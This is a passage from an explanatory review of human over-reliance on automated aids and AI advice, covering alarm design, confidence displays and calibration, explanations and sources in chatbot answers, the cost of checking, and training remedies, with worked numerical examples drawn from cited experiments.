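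Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions or sending every marked bag straight to a second inspection. Automatic referral spares the screener from deciding whether the alarm is right, but it is slow because current machines give false alarms on 6–20% of bags. Some countries therefore still leave the decision to the screener.

### Silence as reassurance

When medical AI gives no alert, a clinician may take this as evidence that the patient is well. Karraz and Shahin call this medical form of reliance on silence "AI omission trust". They argue that it grows as clinicians come to trust a system, and that time pressure worsens it by encouraging them to stop looking. They also expect it to be hard to detect from incident reports. If an AI misses a tumour and the radiologist then misses it too, the report may show only the radiologist's error.

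They support this with theory and a thought experiment, but have not measured it in clinicians. Skitka's flight experiment is still the more direct evidence that silence can mislead people. Students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one did.

Silence justifies some reassurance. With the single alarm described above, it lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900, so a clinician who looked just as hard at every silent case would be using her time badly. But silence is much weaker evidence of safety in some cases than in others. Suppose that in one group of patients the condition affects 1 in 10 and the AI detects only 60% of cases. After a silent result, 1 patient in 22 still has the condition, but the screen looks the same as for any other silent result. Silence provides no evidence about a condition that the system was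 never designed to find. In baggage screening, likewise, a bag without a red frame may still contain a knife.

Karraz and Shahin argue that making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's finding cannot help when the AI is silent, because there is no recommendation to assess. In their example, however, radiologists have to record a judgement only when the AI flags a scan. A hospital could ask for one on every scan before revealing whether the AI had flagged it. That would cover the silent cases too, but it would take far more work.

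### Graded alarms and access to the raw data

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has different signals for different degrees of certainty, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. The two independent alarms in the earlier example could drive a graded alarm instead of sharing a single signal:

| Signal | Cases (of 10,000) | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
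| Red: both alarms fire | 115 | 90.25 | 78% |
| Amber: only one fires | 950 | 9.5 | 1% |
| None | 8,935 | 0.25 | 0.003% |

People now have a good reason to act on every red signal, but also a good reason to ignore amber, and about a tenth of the dangerous cases are amber. If they ignore amber completely, they will deal with at most 90 dangerous cases, fewer than the 95 they could catch by responding to every warning from a single ordinary alarm.

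Another remedy is to let people check each alarm against the raw data, such as the gauge reading or the image itself. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 people, varying the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. Without a way to check, most people ignored many alarms when half or fewer were true. This effect shrank dramatically when they could check, even when checking took more effort. Giving them an additional task changed the result, so checking may help less on a busy ward than in a quiet laboratory.

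Checking also takes time from other work. At two minutes per check, the 590 warnings from the single alarm take nearly 20 hours to check, the 1,065 warnings from either of the two alarms take more than 35 hours, and the 115 red signals alone take less than four hours.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested graded alarms and access to raw data while participants also carried out another task. Participants trusted the graded alarm more than an ordinary one, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. Access to the raw data improved their decisions with both types of alarm, but harmed performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm. Combining the graded alarm with raw-data access gave the best results. The two precautions worked well together because the grading seems to have helped people decide when a check was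 worth their time.

The advantage of graded alarms may depend on checks being easy. When Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made the raw data harder to access in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, the graded alarm no longer did better than an ordinary one. Changing the proportions of the alert types made no difference. The combination may therefore work in a trial with one-click access but not where a check means telephoning another department.

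### Fewer alerts

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to issue fewer alerts, either by raising the threshold or by reserving interruptive alerts, which stop people's work until they respond, for the most serious cases. If a hospital moves minor alerts to a panel at the side of the screen, doctors can carry on working, but a doctor who never opens the panel will see no warning and may assume that nothing is wrong.

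Raising the threshold has a similar side effect. The system misses more dangerous cases, and people may search the silent cases less carefully because the alarm now seems more reliable. Suppose the higher threshold reduces the detection rate from 95% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The share of warnings that are true rises from 16% to 45%, and people now act on 95% of the true ones. The table assumes that people find 40% of the dangerous cases the system misses, as long as they keep searching.

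| | Acted on after a warning | Found despite silence | Total (of 100 dangerous cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, people act on 60% of true warnings | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| Low threshold, people act on 85% of true warnings | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| High threshold, people still search silent cases | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| High threshold, people stop searching | 76 | 0 | 76 |

If people had been acting on only 60% of true warnings, raising the threshold is a large improvement even if they stop searching altogether when the alarm is silent. If they had been acting on 85%, raising it can add at most about one case in 100, and it does harm if they find fewer than 34% of the dangerous cases the alarm misses. A hospital that wants to cut its alerts should therefore first measure how often staff act on the true ones.

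## Confidence displays: trust and where people check

A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each of an AI system's answers is to be right. The software that reads mammograms might mark one region "cancer, 97%" and another "cancer, 58%". The display is like a graded alarm with many more levels, but it comes with every answer, not only with warnings.

The figures can change how much people trust a single answer. A radiologist who would have accepted both findings may doubt the one at 58%. People who don't have time to check every case can also use the figures to choose which ones to examine. If the designer added the display to correct people's trust, this change in where they check is a side effect that can do both good and harm.

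### What calibration means

A confidence display is calibrated if its figures match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers shown at 80% confidence are correct. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, applied this measure to people's confidence in their own answers.

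Suppose an AI shows an average confidence of 70% on 200 cases and is right on 65% of them. On another 800 cases, it shows an average confidence of 98% and is right on 96.25%. The gaps are 5 and 1.75 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives an expected calibration error of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2.4 points.

A confidence display can be well calibrated and still not help people choose which cases to check. For example, an AI that is right 90% of the time and shows 90% on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't distinguish one case from another. The display helps people choose only if errors are concentrated among the cases with low figures.

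A badly calibrated display can still rank cases well. If the AI showed 90% confidence on the 200 weaker cases and 99% on the rest, it would be overconfident, but someone who started with the lowest figures would check the same cases as before. But if they checked only cases below 80%, they would check none.

### How the display moves errors

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, with 70 in the 200 low-confidence cases and 30 in the 800 high-confidence cases. A person finds 80% of the errors in the cases she checks. Without a confidence display, she checks half of the cases at random. With one, she checks every low-confidence case and a tenth of the others.

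| | Cases checked | Low-confidence errors missed | High-confidence errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 500 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Display | 280 | 14 | 27.6 | 41.6 |
| Display, but still 500 checks | 500 | 14 | 21 | 35 |

With the display, she misses almost a third fewer errors and makes 220 fewer checks. This is because 28% of checks on low-confidence cases find an error, compared with 3% of checks on high-confidence cases. But the number of high-confidence errors she misses rises by about half, from 18 to about 28. That number would rise a little even if she still made 500 checks.

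Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm the missed errors do. The display brings no benefit if a missed high-confidence error does about three times as much harm as a missed low-confidence one. The harm could differ this much if treatment begins immediately after a high-confidence answer, while low-confidence answers first go to a meeting where someone might still notice the mistake.

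The exchange also depends on how well the display ranks the cases. If fewer than 45 of the 100 errors were among the low-confidence cases, the person would miss more errors with the display than without it. Such a display could still be informative, since a random fifth of the cases would contain only about 20 errors. It would do harm by leading her to make 220 fewer checks.

### A second precaution for the same cases

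Many precautions are triggered by low confidence. A hospital might add a pop-up that prompts the radiologist to look again whenever the confidence figure is low. In the example, the pop-up adds nothing because she already checks all of those cases.

A second checker may help, but less than expected. Suppose the software sends every low-confidence case to a colleague, who finds 80% of the errors the first person missed. The software can do this whether or not the first person sees the confidence figures. The table gives the number of errors both people miss.

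| | First person sees no figures | First person sees the figures |
|---|---|---|
| No colleague | 60 | 41.6 |
| Colleague reads low-confidence cases | 26.4 | 30.4 |

The colleague catches about 34 errors if the first person has no display, but only about 11 if she has one. The display prevents 18 errors when there is no colleague but causes four when there is one, a reversal called a qualitative interaction. With the colleague in place, the display draws the first person towards cases that somebody else will read anyway and away from the 800 that nobody else will read. If she kept making 500 checks, the pair would miss about 24 errors, slightly fewer than without the display.

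The colleague would still catch more errors by reading the low-confidence cases. That would catch 11 errors, while 200 checks on a random quarter of the high-confidence cases would catch between five and six. But the 14 low-confidence errors that the first person missed may be hard for anyone to see. If the colleague can find fewer than about 40% of them, checking the random high-confidence sample would catch more errors.

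### What people do with the figures

In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with an AI's help. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that people followed the AI more often when it showed high confidence, but that there was no evidence that the confidence figures made their decisions more accurate.

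One possible reason is that doubting an answer only helps someone who has a better one. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which also used income predictions, people working alone were right about 64% of the time. An AI answer shown with a calibrated confidence of 70% is therefore more likely to be right than the average participant's own judgement. Radiologists may have more expertise of their own to rely on when they doubt the AI.

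Cau and Spano's own experiment had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. One group had no AI. The other 240 people saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy on test data (83%), and most of them also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The researchers chose applications on which the AI's confidence was clearly high or low. The table shows their results averaged for each type of case.

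| AI's prediction | Confidence | Number of cases | Agreed with the AI | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% | 3.5 |

People agreed with the AI more often, and found the decisions easier, when its confidence was high. Relying on the confidence figures was a poor strategy in this set of cases, because the AI was right on only half of the high-confidence cases but on three-quarters of the low-confidence ones. When its confidence was low, people rejected correct advice much more often (agreement fell from 88% to 57%) but wrong advice only slightly more often (agreement fell from 79% to 72%).

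These differences may not all come from the display. The confidence figures came from real applications, and an application that is hard for the AI may also be hard for a person. Participants also saw the AI's prediction before they answered, so agreement includes cases where they would have made the same decision alone. There was only one low-confidence error, too few for a firm conclusion about such cases.

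The lower difficulty ratings are indirect evidence that people put less work into high-confidence cases. Cau and Spano did not record which details people examined, so the worked example's assumption about checking is still unconfirmed.

### Confidence shown with an explanation

Designers often put a confidence figure and an explanation on the same screen. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) examines how the two work together, using a reanalysis of data from 242 people who had either made loan decisions or screened job candidates. Each person saw either a local explanation, which gives the factors behind one answer, or a summary of how the model generally works.

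On the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46. The interaction was not significant. The coefficients imply these rates of correct decisions:

| | General summary | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

The local explanation added about nine percentage points when confidence was low and about eight when it was high, so the explanation and the confidence display don't seem to have interfered with each other. But the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the factor by which a local explanation multiplies the odds could be anywhere from about 25% smaller to 50% larger when confidence is high than when it is low.

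This analysis also includes only cases where the AI was right, so deciding correctly meant agreeing with the AI. Two features that made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, would give the same result. The separate analysis of wrong answers covered only 133 low-confidence decisions and left out wrong answers with high confidence, which are the main danger of a confidence display. Its results are also hard to interpret. According to the text, between 11% and 28% of participants copied the wrong answer, depending on the group, but the coefficients imply rates above 60% for the job-screening task.

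Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared a confidence display with five other decision aids in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. They gave each aid to 18 of their 108 participants. Everyone answered each of 20 questions first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with both the suggestion and the aid.

The participants needed some protection from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, 203 of their initial answers were right, and they changed 94 of these to wrong ones after seeing its suggestion. In the group with the confidence display, accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004), but trust ratings did not, and if anything fell slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0. This is consistent with the display helping people use advice selectively.

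The result is weaker evidence for the display than it looks. Participants always saw the aid last, after they had considered the question twice. The display also showed them their own confidence next to the AI's, so the improvement may have come from comparing the two. Several other aids brought no significant improvement, but with 18 people per group, that does not establish that the confidence display was better. Nobody used two aids together, so the experiment provides no evidence about how aids interact.

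### The AI's confidence and people's confidence in themselves

A confidence display affects people's trust in their own judgement as well as in the AI, because their self-confidence moves towards the figures they see.

Li and colleagues showed this with 270 people, who predicted whether each of 120 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. For each stage, the researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's average confidence.

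The distance shrank when people worked with the AI, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and was still about 0.3 smaller than at the start after the AI was removed. People's accuracy did not change. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

The change made most participants' self-confidence less accurate. While the AI was present, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its figure took them further from their real accuracy. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, moving towards its figure was an improvement. More confident people were slightly more accurate at the start (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no significant relationship in the later stages.

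This side effect can weaken other precautions that depend on people knowing when they are unsure, such as a rule that the more confident party decides. Among the third of participants who worked under this rule, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly also got worse joint results (a correlation of −0.43). When the AI only gave advice, people with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct answers but also accepted fewer of its wrong ones. These correlations do not prove that the display caused the worse decisions. A designer who wants to use such a rule could give the AI's confidence to the software without showing it to the person.

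Asking people for their own judgement first did not prevent the shift. Participants recorded their answer and confidence on every question before they saw the AI's, so the influence must have carried over from earlier questions. The shift was smaller among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the last stage their distance from the AI's figure no longer differed significantly from where it had started.

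The income experiment had no group that worked with the AI without seeing its confidence, so part of the shift may come from having help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found that, among 300 people planning events, those randomly given AI advice became more confident in both themselves and the AI. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed important information. But help alone does not easily explain why some people in the income experiment who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the displayed figures probably had some effect of their own.

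### When the figures are wrong

An overconfident display makes people accept too many wrong answers, and an underconfident one makes them reject too many right ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both effects with 126 people who had to name the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

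| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Accuracy gained from the AI (percentage points) | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was on average ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit a calibrated display would have given them. Most of them thought the figures were appropriate, and trust in the AI was about the same in all three groups. Users therefore cannot be expected to notice a miscalibrated display on their own, at least not in a short session.

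In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback after each practice question, and reported the AI's overall performance at the end. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated display now recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more right ones, and the overall result did not improve significantly.

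The warning lowered trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence figures. Average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 with the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 with the underconfident one, although neither had become less accurate. The fall is especially odd for the underconfident AI, because people had just learned that it was better than its figures suggested. They seem to have taken a fault in the display as a sign that the system was generally unreliable, as people may also do after many false alarms.

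Feedback alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since people with a calibrated AI also received it and trusted the AI almost as much as before. But this compares two separate experiments, and Li and colleagues did not test the warning without the feedback. They measured whether participants adopted advice, not how carefully participants checked it, so a warning might still restore checking in work where people can look at a patient's record or a gauge.

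Even then, a general warning could remove the display's main advantage. If it made the person in the worked example go back to checking half of all cases at random, she would miss 60 errors again instead of about 42. When the figures are too high but still rank the cases correctly, correcting them is better than making people distrust them.

Correcting confidence figures is simple if they are all ten points too high, but real errors are rarely so regular. Cau and Spano tried three standard methods of recalibrating the AI for their loan experiment. None reduced its expected calibration error, which was already about six points, so they kept the original figures.

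Recalibration also requires cases with known outcomes at every level of confidence, and a display that directs checking toward low-confidence cases leaves few of these at high confidence. The person in the example checks only 80 high-confidence cases in every 1,000 and finds two or three errors. If the AI's error rate on high-confidence cases doubled, she would find about five, which she could easily put down to chance. Without the display she would check 400 such cases, and the same doubling would raise the number of errors she found from 12 to 24.

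## Explanations, sources and notices about unusual cases

A low confidence figure can give a person reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't help her find out what is wrong with it, whereas an explanation might. The explanation could be the formula behind a prediction, an outline around the part of a scan that most influenced the prediction, or the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer. If the outlined part is a surgical clip, a radiologist can safely dismiss the finding.

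Explanations can also do harm, because reading one takes attention away from the case and a fluent one may make a wrong answer more believable. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of people judging the reasoning of language models, found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who trusted the model more also noticed fewer flaws. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more of an AI's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Of the answers people accepted after reading a summary of the reasoning, 43.6% were wrong, though this share also depends on how many wrong answers the test contained.

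*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help people understand the AI and how reliable it is. A link to a source is closer to the first kind, and a model's formula is closer to the second.

### Visible workings and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a statistical model. One version of the model used two features of the apartment, and the other used eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Some people saw this formula, while others saw a "black box" that gave only the price. The two versions gave the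 same rounded price for all but one apartment, so differences in people's estimates came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last had three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The simple formula priced it at about $1.5 million, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they expected the formula to overprice it because the formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula could tell that the excess came from the bathrooms.

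People who saw the model's workings nevertheless corrected its price less than people with the black box did, both in the first experiment, with 1,250 people (p = 0.003), and in the second, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high (p < 0.001). The evidence from a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms and one bedroom, was mixed. People who saw the workings did not stay significantly closer to the model's price than the black-box group did, but their estimates were further from the real price.

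The visible formula did little to offset this harm. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's prices, but on ordinary apartments they followed those prices no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users.

In the third experiment, a thousand new people priced all twelve apartments before hearing of the model, then saw its prices and revised their own. On both unusual apartments, people who saw the model's workings now did about as well as those who saw a black box (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85).

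Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes, which could work together. The first is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who knew the formula guessed accurately, which gave them a high anchor for the odd apartment. People with the black box seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower. In the third experiment, everyone's anchor was their own earlier estimate.

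The other suggested cause is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment without any coefficients on the screen.

### Adding a notice about the odd apartment

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation with 800 people. Half saw the two-feature formula and half saw the black box. For the odd apartments, some people in each half also saw a red notice about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The researchers no longer asked anyone to guess the model's price, which removed that anchor.

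There were two odd apartments this time, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the 726-square-foot apartment from the earlier experiments, and the other had only 350 square feet. The notice improved people's estimates of both. The table shows, in standard errors, how much less people corrected the model when they could see its formula. A difference of about two or more is statistically significant.

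| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the visible formula, no notice | 3.65 | 3.51 |
| Harm from the visible formula, with notice | 0.00 | 1.64 |

Without the notice, the formula did harm even though people had no guess of their own to anchor on, so such anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. With the notice, neither difference was significant.

One would expect this pattern if the notice cancelled a side effect of the formula. If the formula does harm by distracting people from the strange layout, a notice about the layout should help people who see the formula more than people who don't. A notice that only made everyone more careful would have helped both groups about equally and left the gap between them.

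### Why these results do not yet establish an interaction

A harm that is statistically significant without the notice but not with it does not prove that the notice changed the harm. Suppose the formula raised people's estimates by $50,000 without the notice and by $45,000 with it, each with a standard error of $24,000. Only the first effect would be significant, but the $5,000 difference between them could easily be chance. To test for an interaction, researchers have to compare the two effects directly, here on the additive scale because the effects are in dollars.

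Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not report this test, but a rough version is possible. The four groups had about 200 people each, so the two differences for an apartment probably had similar standard errors. If those standard errors were equal, the standard error of the gap between the differences is about 1.41 times as large as either one. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the interaction is then (3.65 − 0.00) / 1.41, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the notice reduced the harm. For the smaller apartment, it is (3.51 − 1.64) / 1.41, or about 1.3, which is weak evidence. Nearly half of the harm remained for the smaller apartment, again assuming equal standard errors.

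The two results also come from the same people, so they aren't independent confirmations. The data and code for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* are public, so anyone could run the proper test.

Even a clear interaction would not show how the notice worked. It may have drawn people's attention to the layout, as the overload explanation implies, or led them to think the researchers expected a different answer. It may also have made the model less credible on that apartment, though there is little sign that the formula had made the model more credible. People in the first experiment were slightly more confident in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

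The notice was also perfectly accurate, appearing on both odd apartments and no others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but such a model would give false alarms and miss some cases, and people might come to assume that any case it didn't flag was normal. Participants who received notices never saw an odd apartment without one, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have missed it.

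### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

Language models usually explain their answers in prose, which can be persuasive in a way that a formula is not. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

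Half of Theta's answers were right, half included an explanation, and half included three links to real web pages. These features appeared in every combination, and each participant saw each combination once. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often their final answer agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
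|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

With no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

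Explanations may have weakened the protection that sources gave. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation but by only 5.9 with one. The additive interaction is therefore 4.1 points, with a standard error of roughly 4.8 if the answers are treated as independent. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues found no significant interaction between explanations and sources in how often people agreed with Theta.

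Explanations and sources did interact in their effects on people's ratings. Each made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, but the two together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was still large. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people with neither feature wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 26% of people with both. A designer who relies on follow-up questions to expose errors should count this drop as a side effect.

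Whether to add explanations to sources depends partly on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, explanations and sources together would produce more correct final answers than sources alone if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right on 900 of 1,000 questions, people would give about 742 correct answers with both features and 692 with sources alone, but they would also accept 77 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 68. A designer who cares mainly about those errors might leave the explanations out. These figures are only illustrations, because people would probably trust such an accurate AI more than they trusted Theta.

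### Contradictions and unopened links

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not the two-thirds given in the answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations and about 73% of those with no explanation.

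The contradictions arose naturally in ChatGPT's text, and the researchers did not assign them at random. They occurred on only three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers easier to doubt for other reasons. Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its explanation contradicted.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link on only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if there were none. People chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may be because those who did were already more careful or suspicious.

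Opening a source was therefore far from complete protection, even though these sources were real and mostly accurate. Some participants also took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could have the same effect on these participants without helping anyone find an error.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In their account, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task oneself. Many earlier experiments found no such benefit, and the researchers suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task.

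In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, either highlighted on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

As predicted, highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. The estimate for medium mazes was in the predicted direction, a reduction, but was too uncertain to confirm it. People accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighted routes, and did no better with written directions than with no explanation.

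In another study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, each with about three wrong answers, and the researchers compared them with groups recruited earlier. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. The researchers also varied explanations in that study but reported the two effects separately, so it is not known whether the bonus changed the effect of the explanations. In the last study, people were willing to give up more pay for explanations that were easier to read, and for explanations of harder mazes.

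For example, suppose a person would spend up to five minutes to avoid one wrong answer. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the error is worth up to one minute of the person's time (0.2 × 5).

| | Time to solve alone | Time to check the explanation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted route | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | Solves it | Checks the route |
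| Hard maze, highlighted route | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | Accepts the AI's answer | Checks the route |
| Hard maze, written directions | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Accepts the AI's answer | Accepts the AI's answer |

The explanation reduces over-reliance only in the second row. It doesn't in the third row because checking, though easier than solving the maze, still takes more effort than it is worth to the person.

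A filter that removes some of the AI's errors could make even a good explanation useless. If it reduces the error rate from 20% to 5%, a check that takes 30 seconds is worth only 15, so the person stops checking. In 1,000 hard mazes, she caught all 200 errors without the filter, but with it she misses all 50 that remain. Real people would value checks differently, so checking would decline gradually.

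### How well the cost account fits the other experiments

The apartment formula made the model's price easier to predict, but hardly made it easier to judge whether the price was right. Multiplying out the coefficients only confirms the model's arithmetic. A highlighted route through a maze does let people check the answer, because they can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The formula therefore helped little, as we would expect if explanations work by making answers easier to check.

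This account does not explain why the formula did harm. If people could ignore an explanation that was not worth reading, it would at worst have no effect. The harm makes more sense if people cannot easily ignore what is on the screen, as the overload account assumes. The notice fits both accounts because it drew attention to the layout and made the problem almost effortless to find.

The results for sources fit the account based on the effort of checking fairly well. Under the experiment's rules, people could check answers only by opening the links, and this took effort. They spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not, which may be why they opened so few links. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers similar evidence from data analysis. People rated a chatbot's wrong claims as less accurate when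 citations led them to the steps of the analysis than when they saw computer code or no explanation. The researchers thought this was probably because the steps were easier to follow than the code.

Theta's explanations are harder to fit into this account. They made people accept more wrong answers, whereas written directions in the maze studies did not increase over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. This is possibly because a fluent paragraph about human biology can make a false claim sound well informed, in a way that a list of turns can't make a route sound more plausible. The effort of checking seems to explain when people use an explanation to find errors, but credibility and distraction are needed to explain why an explanation sometimes leaves them worse off.

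Designers struggle to find explanations that are easy enough to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that few existing techniques produce explanations that take substantially less work to verify than doing the task by hand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. That would reduce distraction, but if people weigh the effort of checking, even one extra click will discourage some of them from looking. Hiding the workings is therefore worthwhile when they are a formula that can't help users tell whether an answer is wrong, but not when they are a highlighted route that can.

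## Training, reminders to verify and forced first judgements

An explanation helps only the people who look at it, even if it is easy to check, so many precautions are meant to get people to make more effort. Training takes place in advance and either teaches people how the automation fails or lets them experience a failure. Reminders to verify are given at the moment of decision. Cognitive forcing makes people stop, think or act before they can see or use the advice.

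Extra checking takes effort away from other work. If a doctor with 1,000 cases spends two extra minutes on each of the 200 hardest ones without working longer hours, she has 30 seconds less for each of the other 800. Designers therefore need to know what people stop doing when they check more, as well as whether the extra checking finds errors.

### Training, a prompt and a second person in one experiment

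After finding that an aid creates errors of its own, Skitka tested three remedies together in a second flight experiment. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs, each completing four simulated flights. She used the same kind of automated aid as before and again warned everyone that it could fail. Each crew had six chances to make each kind of error.

In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the displays while working through 75 multiplication problems.

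Each crew received one of three kinds of training. In normal training, crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and in a stricter version they learned that they had to. In the fullest version, crews also learned about omission and commission errors and people's tendency to rely on aids too much, and were told to watch the displays even when the aid was silent. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

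| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about both kinds of error, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

Crews who learned about omission and commission errors made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with normal training. Neither the prompt to verify nor the presence of a second person had a significant effect on commission errors. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

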